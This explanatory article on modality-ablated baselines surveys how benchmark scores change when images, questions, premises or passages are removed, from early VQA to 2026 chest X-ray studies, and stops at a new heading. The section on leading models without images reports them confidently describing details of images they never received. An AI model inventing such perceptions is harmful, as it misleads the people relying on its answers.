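# Modality-ablated baselines: testing whether an AI evaluation needs the input it claims to test

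## What is a modality-ablated baseline, and what does it check?

A modality-ablated baseline is an AI model's score on a test with one kind of input removed, such as the picture that goes with each question. The tester keeps the items and the scoring the same, runs the model again and compares the two scores. If the score without the input is still well above what guessing would produce, the test measures something besides the ability it is named for. Researchers have run such checks since the first datasets of questions about images, and now also run them on video tests and on tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

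*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an item from a popular image test that pairs a photograph with the question "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" The correct answer is "circle". A model can answer correctly with or without the photograph, because the question contains the answer, so a correct answer is no evidence that the model can see.

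Another of their examples, "What is the capital of Nebraska?", needs only general knowledge. They suggest asking instead for the capital of the area highlighted in the image, so that the model has to identify the state from the picture.

Other faulty questions are harder to spot. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one about the colour of a sidewalk. The photograph contains the answer, but the question and its options favour "gray" so strongly that a model can answer without seeing the photograph. A person checking the questions by eye might well miss this flaw, and running a model without the image is more likely to catch it.

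### What a score stands for

An evaluation is a procedure for finding out what an AI model can do, or tends to do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance defines capability evaluations as tests of how well models perform certain tasks, and says evaluators should decide in advance exactly which capability they mean to measure.

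A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Each entry, called an item, consists of the inputs, a question and the correct answer. A modality is a kind of input, such as text, image, video or audio, and a multimodal item combines at least two of them. The model picks from a list of options in a multiple-choice item and writes its own answer in a free-form item.

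Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about the phenomenon. Of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed, 53% offered some evidence of it. They recommend, among other things, that a benchmark measure the phenomenon and nothing else, and an ablation is an easy way to check the "nothing else" part.

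The usual problem is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, including those of the real world. For judging a benchmark, a slightly wider definition is more useful, in which a shortcut is any way to reach the correct answer without the ability the item is meant to test. A model can do this by using the wording, general knowledge, a set of options with only one plausible answer, or memory. Chen and colleagues found models answering questions that plainly need a picture without being shown it, and they suspect that those questions had leaked into the training data.

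A score also needs to be compared with the chance score, the result expected from random guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options, for instance.

### The main ablations

Each ablation takes something different away, and so tests a different claim about the benchmark.

| Ablation | What the model gets | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The question and any options | The items need the picture |
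| Options only | The answer options, with neither question nor image | The options do not give the answer away |
| No question | The image and any options | The items need the question |
| Single frame | One frame of the video, with the question | The items need more than a still picture |
| Shuffled frames | The frames in random order, with the question | The items need the order of events |
| Another item's image | The question with the wrong picture | The answer depends on what this particular picture shows |
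| Do-nothing agent | The task, which the agent ends at once without acting | Passing requires the agent to do something |

The most common baseline is the no-image run, and its result is called the blind score. In mirage mode, the prompt doesn't mention that the image is missing, and the model often answers as if it had one. In guess mode, the prompt states that the image is missing and asks for a best guess. The term "mirage" comes from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which found that the same model scored differently in the two modes. Some mixed benchmarks also contain a text-only subset, made up of items that never had an image. A score on that subset is not an ablation, because its questions are different from the ones that come with images.

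To show that an item tests image and text *together*, a tester has to run it once without the image and once without the question. Zhang and colleagues sort items into those that can be answered from the text alone, from the image alone, from either alone, or only from both. An item of the last kind might ask which numbered points on a graph of a nerve impulse mark the resting potential. Answering it requires both the question and the graph. A blind run, which removes only the image, can't distinguish such an item from one that can be answered from the image and the options without the question.

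Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, separately removed the question and the image from items in PoVisLE, their benchmark of image questions about Polish culture and language. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 62.5% on the complete multiple-choice items. It scored 47.7% without the question, so for many items the image and the options were enough to identify the answer. Without the image, it scored 24.0%. The benchmark is therefore fairly good at testing whether a model can use the image, but its multiple-choice part is a weaker test of whether the model understands the question. On free-form items, which have no options, the score without the question was zero.

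Removing an image can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to the benchmark, for instance if the model refuses to answer without a picture. Swapping in another item's image guards against this by keeping the format intact. *NepOOC-M* (2026), which introduces a Nepali and English benchmark for detecting images used out of context, tested models trained on images and captions together. It swapped the test images between pairs and, separately, replaced them with black ones. At most one of 228 predictions changed in any run, and the score, averaged over the answer classes, stayed at about 94 out of 100, so the models had learned to do the task from the captions.

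For agents, the input to remove is the agent's view of its environment, and the crudest ablation is an agent that never looks or acts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines task validity as the requirement that an agent should be able to solve a task if, and only if, it has the capability being tested. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, which violates the "only if" condition. Ablations can find faults of this kind, but they can't check the "if" condition, because an agent that does nothing also fails impossible tasks. Similarly, an image question can be badly made even if models score low on it without the image.

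### Three ways to compare the scores

Call the score with every intended input present the full-input score. Three summary measures are in use.

The vision gap is the full-input score minus the blind score, in percentage points. The raw ratio is the blind score divided by the full-input score; Asadi and colleagues call it the "mirage score". Chance-corrected retention first takes the chance score off both:

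retention = (blind score − chance score) ÷ (full-input score − chance score)

On a hypothetical benchmark of four-option questions, a model scores 70% with the images and 50% without them. The gap is 20 points, and the raw ratio is 50 ÷ 70, or 0.71. Random guessing would score 25%, so retention subtracts 25 from both scores, which gives (50 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25) = 25 ÷ 45, or 0.56. The model therefore keeps a little over half of its above-chance performance without the images. The raw ratio is higher because it includes the points that guessing would earn.

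A simple calculation shows why the subtraction is the right correction. Suppose a model can answer a share *p* of the questions without guessing and picks at random among four options for the rest. Its expected score is *p* + (1 − *p*)/4. A score of 70% then corresponds to a *p* of 60%, and a score of 50% to a *p* of one third. Dividing one third by 0.6 again gives 0.56. Retention therefore compares the share of questions the model can answer without the pictures to the share it can answer with them. Real models do not guess evenly, so this is an idealisation, but the raw ratio has no comparable interpretation.

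If every question were yes or no, the same 70% and 50% scores would leave the gap at 20 points and the raw ratio at 0.71, but retention would be zero because random guessing would also score 50%.

Published results show contrasts nearly as sharp. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on seven image benchmarks with and without the images. The table gives their multiple-choice results for four of the benchmarks, along with the vision gap calculated from their scores.

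| Benchmark | Full input | Blind | Chance | Vision gap | Raw ratio | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 8.4 points | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 7.1 points | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMVP | 66.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.0 points | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 29.3 points | 0.47 | −0.03 |

BLINK, a test of visual perception, depends more on its images than MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, although the two look about equally dependent if only the raw ratios or only the gaps are compared. Many BLINK questions have fewer than four options, which puts chance at 37.7%, and the blind model barely beat that. On MathVerse, the blind model beat chance by 13 points and kept about two thirds of the above-chance accuracy it had with the diagrams. The 95% intervals for retention, 0.09 to 0.45 on BLINK and 0.57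 to 0.74 on MathVerse, do not overlap. BLINK's interval is wide because this model is not much better than chance there even with the pictures.

Chen and colleagues assembled the MMStar benchmark after filtering out items that text-only models could answer. The blind model did no better than guessing on it, even though the raw ratio of its score to the score with vision was 0.47.

### Where the chance score comes from

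The corrected measure depends on the chance score, which takes some judgement to choose. Ye and colleagues use 1/*k* for a multiple-choice item with *k* options and average over all items. They reasonably set chance at zero for free-form answers, because a random string of words or digits almost never matches the right answer. Retention then equals the raw ratio. On the free-form part of MathVerse, the model scored 5.5% with the image and 1.9% without it, so both measures are 0.34.

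The chance level should depend on how many answers are really possible, even if the response format is called free-form. HallusionBench, a test for visual illusions and invented details, has yes-or-no questions that the model answers in free text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 59.8% with the images and 47.5% without. If chance is set at zero, retention (the share of above-chance accuracy that remains without the images) is 0.79, which suggests that the benchmark barely tests the use of images. If chance is set at 50%, retention is −0.26, which suggests that the model does need the images. Ye and colleagues report both figures, but the second is surely closer to the truth because each question has only two possible answers.

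The chance level also depends on the scoring rule. On PoVisLE, Kołos and colleagues show each multiple-choice item several times with the options in rotated order, and give credit only if the model is right every time. A guesser would get a four-option item right all four times in about 0.4% of cases, and the random baseline they report for these items is 0.38%. GPT-5.4's blind score of 24.0% is therefore far above chance, with a retention of 0.38, even though it is close to what guessing would score on ordinary four-option items. On the benchmark's yes/no items, GPT-5.4 scored 78.7% with the image and 52.2% without it. The raw ratio is 0.66, but retention is only 0.08 because chance is 50%.

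Even plain multiple-choice items have more than one defensible chance score. If the correct answers are unevenly spread, a model can beat random guessing by always giving the most common one. *SAW-Bench* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), a video benchmark about an observer's own position and movement, reports 27.5% for random answers and 29.6% for always giving the most frequent answer. GPT-5.2 scored 41.0% with the video and 31.3% without it. Its retention is 0.28 against the first chance score and 0.16 against the second, so a two-point difference in the chance score nearly halves the result. Using the higher chance score tests more strictly whether the text of an individual question helps, because it also removes what a model could gain from the overall pattern of answers.

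Retention becomes unreliable when the full-input score is close to chance, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Ye and colleagues ran InternVL3-9B, another open model, on multiple-choice questions from a training dataset, where it scored 29.4% with the images against a chance score of 26.8%. Its retention was −2.4, with an interval from −18 to 6.5. Google's Gemma-3 scored below chance on the same questions even with the images, which leaves retention undefined. Results like these are not evidence for or against the questions needing the images, because neither model showed much ability to answer them even with the images.

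## How much of early visual question answering could be done without the image?

About half of early visual question answering could be done without the image, judging by the first large dataset. Researchers established this between 2015 and 2018 with small neural networks that they trained from scratch on each dataset. Newer models and benchmarks have since replaced these networks and datasets, but the main ways of detecting and reducing the problem come from this period.

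In early visual question answering, a blind baseline was usually a separate network that researchers trained on a dataset's questions and answers, without the images, and tested on new questions from the same dataset. It could therefore learn which answers were common in that dataset and which clues the questions' wording contained. Today, researchers usually just withhold the image from a general-purpose model.

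### The first VQA dataset

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set the task of free-form visual question answering, in which a model is given a photograph and a question in ordinary English and must produce a short answer. They paid online workers to write three questions for each of 204,721 photographs, and collected answers to each question from ten people. A model's answer earned full marks if at least three of the ten people had given it, and partial marks if one or two had.

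They also tried to prevent blind answering. The instructions asked workers to stump a "smart robot" with questions that needed the image.

The best network scored 57.8% with the photograph and the question. A network that got only the question scored 50.4%, and answering "yes" to everything scored 29.7%. The vision gap was about 7 points, and retention was 0.74 if answering "yes" to everything counts as the chance score. Most of the gain from the photograph came from questions with more varied answers, on which the score rose from 30.0% to 43.1%. On yes/no questions and questions about numbers, it rose by only about 2 points.

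People who answered without the photograph scored 40.8%, almost 10 points below the blind network. Both could use the wording of the questions, but the network had also learned from the training set which answers were common. With the photograph, people scored 83.3%, over 40 points higher, so many of the questions did need the image. The network's scores with and without the image differed little partly because it could extract so little information from a photograph.

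The blind network could exploit obvious regularities. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was correct for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%.

Part of the cause was that workers looked at the photograph while writing the questions, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless they can see one. As a result, the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time.

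### Answering from the options alone

Multiple-choice questions gave models another shortcut. Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, used Visual7W, a dataset of four-option questions with incorrect answers written by people. Their network took an image, a question and one candidate answer, and predicted whether the combination was correct. This made it easy to train versions without some of those inputs.

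| Input to the network | Accuracy on Visual7W |
|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% |
| Options and question | 58.5% |
| Options and image | 63.8% |
| Options, question and image | 67.1% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Two earlier networks given both the image and the question had scored 52.1% and 55.6%. A network given neither scored higher than the first and close to the second. When given the image but not the question, this network also scored higher than the strongest earlier network, which had scored 62.2%.

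Much of what the partial-input networks had learned was specific to the dataset. When Jabri and colleagues trained the same designs on the VQA dataset and tested them on Visual7W, accuracy fell from 58.5% to 41.1% for the version given the options and question. For the version given the options and image, it fell from 63.8% to 29.4%, only a little above chance.

How much the image helped also depended on the type of question. On questions about what someone or something was doing, the full network scored about 77%, against 63% for the version without the image. On counting questions, the scores were 56% and 55%. On "why" questions, they were 68% and 64%. A model could plausibly do well on "why" questions without the image. For example, one question was "Why is the ground white?", and the options were snow, sand, stones and concrete.

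Jabri and colleagues offered two explanations for why simple networks did so well. The leading models might have been the ones that exploited the datasets' biases best, or all the models of the time might have been too weak for the task and so scored similarly. Both are probably right, since the lopsided answers gave models plenty of bias to exploit, and the large benefit people got from the photographs in the VQA dataset suggests that the models were also weak.

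### Balanced pairs

To keep a blind model from exploiting uneven answers, a dataset has to balance the answers to each individual question. Balancing them only across the whole dataset, for instance by having as many "yes" answers as "no" answers, isn't enough, because a blind model could still learn that questions about clocks have the answer "yes" and questions about something else have the answer "no".

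In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) built pairs of nearly identical clip-art scenes for which the same yes/no question has opposite answers. They showed a worker a scene, a question and its answer, and asked for the smallest change to the scene that would reverse the answer. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", the worker could drag the sun into open sky. Ten people then answered the question for the new scene. A blind model receives only the question, so it gives the same answer for both scenes and must be wrong on one of them.

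Before balancing, a blind network scored 78.9% on these questions and the best network with access to the scene scored 79.2%, so seeing the scene barely improved accuracy. On the balanced test set, the blind network fell to 66.0%. It stayed above 50% partly because the scoring gave partial credit where people disagreed, and partly because about a fifth of the test scenes had no partner with the opposite answer. When Zhang, Goyal and colleagues retrained both networks on balanced data, the blind network scored 63.3%, slightly less than answering "no" every time, and the network with the scene scored 74.7%.

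They also tried a stricter rule that gave credit only if a model was right about both scenes in a pair. A blind model scores zero under this rule by construction. The network that had scored 79.2% on the original test got only 9.8% of the pairs right, so its high score did not show that it could tell the two scenes apart. After training on balanced data, it got 34.7% of the pairs right.

Photographs are harder to edit than clip art, so Goyal and colleagues instead looked for a similar photograph to pair with each one in the VQA dataset. They used a vision network to find the 24 most similar photographs, and a worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For "What is the woman doing?", for example, the second photograph also had to show a woman. Ten new people then answered the question for that photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1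 million pairs of questions and images, nearly twice as many as the original.

The table shows how the scores changed. The basic network has a similar design to the question-only one but also takes the image as input. MCB (Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling) won the 2016 VQA competition.

| Model | Trained and tested on original data | Trained on original, tested on balanced data | Trained on balanced data of similar size, tested on balanced data |
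|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.4% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| Basic network with image | 54.4% | 47.6% | 49.2% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% |

All three trained networks scored between 6 and 7 points lower on the balanced test. The networks with images lost about as much as the blind one, which suggests they had relied on the same regularities. Some of their loss may instead come from the harder visual task of telling two similar photographs apart. But MCB's score fell most on yes/no questions, from 81.2% to 70.4%, where blind guessing had worked best.

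Balancing the data weakened the language prior (the advantage a model gets from knowing which answers usually go with which questions), but much of it remained. When chance is defined as the score from answering "yes" to every question, the basic network's retention fell from 0.77 on the original data to 0.69 on balanced data of similar size. The question-only network still scored 43.0% when trained on the full balanced set.

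One reason is that workers could not find a suitable partner among the 24 photographs for 22% of the original questions. For example, it is hard to find a picture in which the answer to "What color is the banana?" is not "yellow". Another is that for about 9% of the questions, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as for the original photograph.

Even with perfect pairs, a blind model could be right half the time if it always gave one of the two correct answers. It could improve its guesses by learning that the answer to a question about sport is likely to be "baseball" or "tennis". Balancing spread the answers more evenly within each type of question, but they were still far from uniform. The training and test questions also had similar answer patterns, so any bias left in the training data still helped a model on the test.

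### Changing the answers between training and test

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, broke the link between training and test answers by re-splitting the data. They pooled the training and validation questions of each VQA version and grouped them by opening words and answer. For example, all the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" formed one group. They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set.

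A model that learned to answer "white" whenever it saw those opening words would therefore almost always be wrong on the test. Both sets had the same kind of photographs, and nearly all the words in the test questions also appeared in training. The resulting dataset is called VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

Every existing model tested did much worse. The table gives the results for the version built from VQA v2. Neural Module Networks build a separate network for each question from smaller parts, and Stacked Attention Networks give some regions of the image more weight than others, depending on the question.

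| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Question only | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Basic network with image | 51.6% | 19.7% |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB | 59.7% | 36.3% |

The basic network and Neural Module Networks had almost identical scores on VQA v2 but were nearly 8 points apart on VQA-CP, so the VQA v2 scores had missed a real difference between them. On number questions in VQA-CP, MCB scored 12.0% and the question-only network 11.6%, so the image was of almost no use for counting when the usual numbers no longer applied.

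Agrawal, Batra and colleagues also built a network that separates recognising what is in the picture from deciding what kind of answer the question needs. It scored 31.3% on VQA-CP, against 25.0% for the Stacked Attention Networks they based it on. On the standard VQA v2 benchmark it scored lower, at 48.2% against 52.0%, so a researcher who looked only at that benchmark would have chosen the model that depended more on the prior.

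VQA-CP makes the training prior misleading, and MCB got only 41.0% even on yes/no questions. A low score shows that a model relied on the prior, but not how well it would do if the prior were uninformative. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly cites VQA-CP as an example of a training failure, in which biased training data keeps a model from generalising, and distinguishes this from giveaways in the test set itself.

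### The same discovery in text

Researchers working only with text found the same problem. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or must be false (contradiction). The partial-input check hides the premise, which should leave the model little basis for choosing an answer.

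Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. On SNLI, a large and popular dataset, it was right 67.0% of the time, while always choosing the most common label was right 34.3% of the time. On MultiNLI, a successor that covers more kinds of writing, it scored about 53%, against about 35% for the most common label.

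The clues to the label came from the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a premise, they often added "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping. For an entailed sentence, they chose vaguer words, such as "animal" for "dog". For a neutral one, they tended to add a purpose or a cause, which made the sentence longer. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. SNLI's writers were given a worked example in which "Two dogs are running through a field" became "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs of entailment in the dataset.

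Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into Easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. As with VQA-CP, the Hard score is a biased measure of ability, because the wording of those items points to the wrong label. But a model that ignored the premise would score far below 72.7% on them.

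The problem varied a lot between datasets. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a hypothesis-only neural network on ten of them. It did better than always giving the most common label on six datasets, and no better on the other four. It scored 69.0% on SNLI, and 86.6% on a dataset about the roles that people and things play in a sentence, where the best published result was 80.6%. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had been asked to write the hypotheses.

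Poliak and colleagues noted that some success without the premise may be legitimate if it comes from knowledge about the world. They were more concerned about success that comes from statistical accidents in the data.

Reading comprehension has two inputs to remove, the passage and the question. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) corrupted the data without changing each network's design. They either assigned questions to passages at random or replaced the passages with random words that still contained the candidate answers.

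| Task | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| CNN news articles | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the correct answer (F1) | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

The Children's Book Test gives a model twenty sentences from a story and asks it to choose the missing word in the next sentence from ten candidates. For prepositions, one network did slightly better without the story, presumably because the sentence around the gap is usually enough. For names, a stronger network did better with the story but was still right half the time without it. Even where the story mattered, a model might not need all of it. One network scored 22.8% on missing names with only the last sentence of the story and 22.6% with all twenty.

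Baselines given only part of the input did much worse on the CNN and SQuAD datasets. CNN replaces the names in its articles with anonymous markers, so a model cannot use what it has learned about particular people. SQuAD requires the model to pick out the answer from the words of the passage, so a model given only the question has very little information to work from.

Kaushik and Lipton recommended that papers on new datasets and new models report scores with the question removed and with the passage removed. They suspected that a paper introducing a dataset was more likely to be accepted if it left out unfavourable results of this kind. Poliak and colleagues asked for hypothesis-only scores in future dataset reports.

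## Can current image benchmarks still be answered from text alone?

On some current image benchmarks, models still score well above chance from text alone. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, correctly answered between 44% and 48% of the questions on three expert-level benchmarks without the images, while guessing would score 20% or 25%. On other recent benchmarks, models without the image score close to chance. But on several benchmarks that are hard to answer without the image, a model can often pick the right option from the image without seeing the question.

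### Filtering questions with text-only models

By 2024, general-purpose language models had learned enough to attempt most benchmark questions without first training on the dataset, and benchmark designers began using them to filter questions. A designer gives the questions to several text-only models and discards those that too many models answer correctly.

Chen and colleagues built MMStar this way in 2024, and the filter seems to have worked, at least against the small blind model described earlier.

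MMMU-Pro is a filtered successor to MMMU, a widely used set of college-level problems from exams and textbooks. According to *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026), MMMU-Pro's designers removed every question that at least three of four text-only models could solve. This rule keeps questions that only one or two of the models solved. It also depends on what those four models knew, and a later model may know more or may have seen the published questions during training.

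### Leading models without the images

Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks, with the visual input and, in mirage mode, without it. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Two benchmarks, Video-MMMU and Video-MME, use video. The others are MMMU-Pro and three medical or biological tests: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine).

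On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model on every benchmark, the score without images was higher than the number of points the images added.

This comparison favours the blind score because it counts lucky guesses as non-visual ability. In VQA-RAD, the clearest case, every question is yes or no, so random guessing scores 50% without the images, and the images can then add at most another 50 points. The blind score could be smaller than the gain from images only if the model did worse than chance. The 70% to 80% average has the same problem because it averages raw ratios, and this may partly explain why medical benchmarks came out so high.

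Asadi and colleagues give exact counts of the questions that three of the models answered blind on three of the benchmarks, so the scores can be corrected for guessing. The last three columns of the table are calculated from their figures. Chance is 25% on MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, and 20% on the other two, which have five.

| Benchmark | Model | Full input | Blind | Blind score above chance | Added by the images | Retention |
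|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 22.9 points | 28.1 points | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 24.6 points | 18.4 points | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 19.6 points | 36.4 points | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 23.9 points | 21.6 points | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 29.2 points | 16.7 points | 0.64 |
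| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 17.9 points | 39.9 points | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 23.8 points | 17.7 points | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 24.9 points | 18.6 points | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 12.1 points | 36.7 points | 0.25 |

Without the images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions, or 47.9%. Adding the images raised its score by 28.1 points. The blind score is larger than that gain, as the paper claims, but guessing would earn 25 of the 47.9 points. The text therefore contributed 22.9 points, less than the images did. Subtracting the guessing score also reverses the claim for Gemini 3 Pro on all three benchmarks, but not for the other five model-benchmark pairs.

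Gemini 3 Pro's results on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA contradict the claim even before any correction, because adding the images raised its score by more than it had scored without them. The counts come from a different part of the paper, about cleaning benchmarks, and may be from different runs, which might explain the mismatch.

The corrected figures are still high. MMMU-Pro's designers tried to remove questions that a model could answer from text, yet GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about half of their above-chance accuracy on it without the images. The results also differ a lot between models. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score with the images on all three benchmarks and the worst score without them, so testing only one model without images would give a misleading idea of how much of MicroVQA needs them.

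Some of the blind success is probably legitimate, since a description of a patient's symptoms can narrow down the diagnosis without a scan, and a doctor would use it too. But some of it seems to come from familiarity with the benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, which should make no difference to a model working out each answer from the question. Asadi and colleagues suspect that models have learned the structure of these datasets, and some leaked test questions, from the public internet. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks in guess mode, so a designer who checks questions only in that mode could miss some that a model can answer without the image.

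Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as X-rays, bird photographs and number plates, and sent them to various models with no image attached. The models often didn't mention that the image was missing, and on average they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When the prompt included a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described details of the missing images 90% to 100% of the time. So if a software fault dropped the images during an evaluation, the answers might still look normal and the score respectable.

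### Chest X-rays

Medical benchmarks matter more than most, because people may take a high score as evidence that a model can read scans. Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer from text alone on ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the public training questions with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test set, it outscored all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

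The language model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions. Like the blind networks of 2015, it learned patterns in how the questions and options were written, and these carried over to the test because the test questions came from the same source. This gave it an advantage over the radiologists, who had not studied 100,000 questions of the same kind. A model can therefore beat radiologists on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray, but this is not evidence that the leading models ignore X-rays.

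A tester can find out whether a model *does* use the X-ray by changing the picture and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this with eight openly available systems: five multimodal models, two text-only models for comparison, and a simple classifier that saw only the image. The test had 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most about whether a particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs, was present.

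The better text-only model, MedGemma-27B-text, scored 55.3% without the X-rays. Among the multimodal models, which were given them, Gemma-4-26B scored highest at 68.8%, but two others scored below the text-only model, at 47.9% and 46.6%.

The text-only score of 55.3% is only 3.3 points higher than the 52.0% that answering "no" to every question would score. It also excludes questions that the model declined to answer, often with a request for the image. Counting those as wrong lowers the score to 49.8%.

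The text-only model's score depended heavily on the mix of questions. In one block of 452 questions, every finding was present, and the model scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered "yes". It beat Gemma-4-26B, which received the X-rays but sometimes wrongly answered "no". In another block of 1,400 questions, where "yes" and "no" were almost equally common, the text-only model scored 46.4%. For the 1,976 questions whose answers depend on the X-ray, Lotfinia and colleagues averaged the accuracy on "yes" questions and "no" questions, so that a constant answer would score 50%. Gemma-4-26B scored 63.4% and the text-only model 53.0%.

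The swap test replaced each X-ray with one from another patient. In one version, the question had the same correct answer for both X-rays, so a model that answered correctly before the swap should keep its answer. In the other version, the new X-ray had the opposite correct answer, so the model should change its answer.

| Model | Correct answers that changed, opposite answer now right | Correct answers that changed, same answer still right |
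|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical-imaging model, answered "yes" to everything. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often whether or not it should have, so the changes had little to do with the finding. The other three models used the X-rays, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same after a swap that should have reversed them. Each model behaved the same way on a second dataset, CheXpert.

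Use of the image also varied by finding, which a single overall score would not show. The three image-using models and the image-only classifier changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) when the opposite answer became right. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of these four systems changed only 2% to 6%.

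Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out parts of the X-rays. Radiologists had marked the finding in the 452 images that contained one. Covering the marked area changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of the correct answers from the three models that used the images. Covering an equal area in a far corner changed 3% to 10%. The marked area therefore mattered more, but most correct answers stayed the same without it. Some of these may have come from the image, since a disease can leave signs elsewhere in the chest and some X-rays had more than one marked area, only one of which was covered.

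In a separate comparison on 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, both higher than all eight systems, which scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. This is an important change from the paper's June 2026 abstract, which covered nine systems and reported that a text-only model was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist. The gap between the text-only model and the best multimodal model also grew, from 5.7 points in the abstract to 13.5 points in the revised version. The revised results still support the conclusion that accuracy alone cannot establish whether a model uses the X-ray, but they no longer support the claim that text alone is almost as good as the best multimodal model.

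### Benchmarks from 2026

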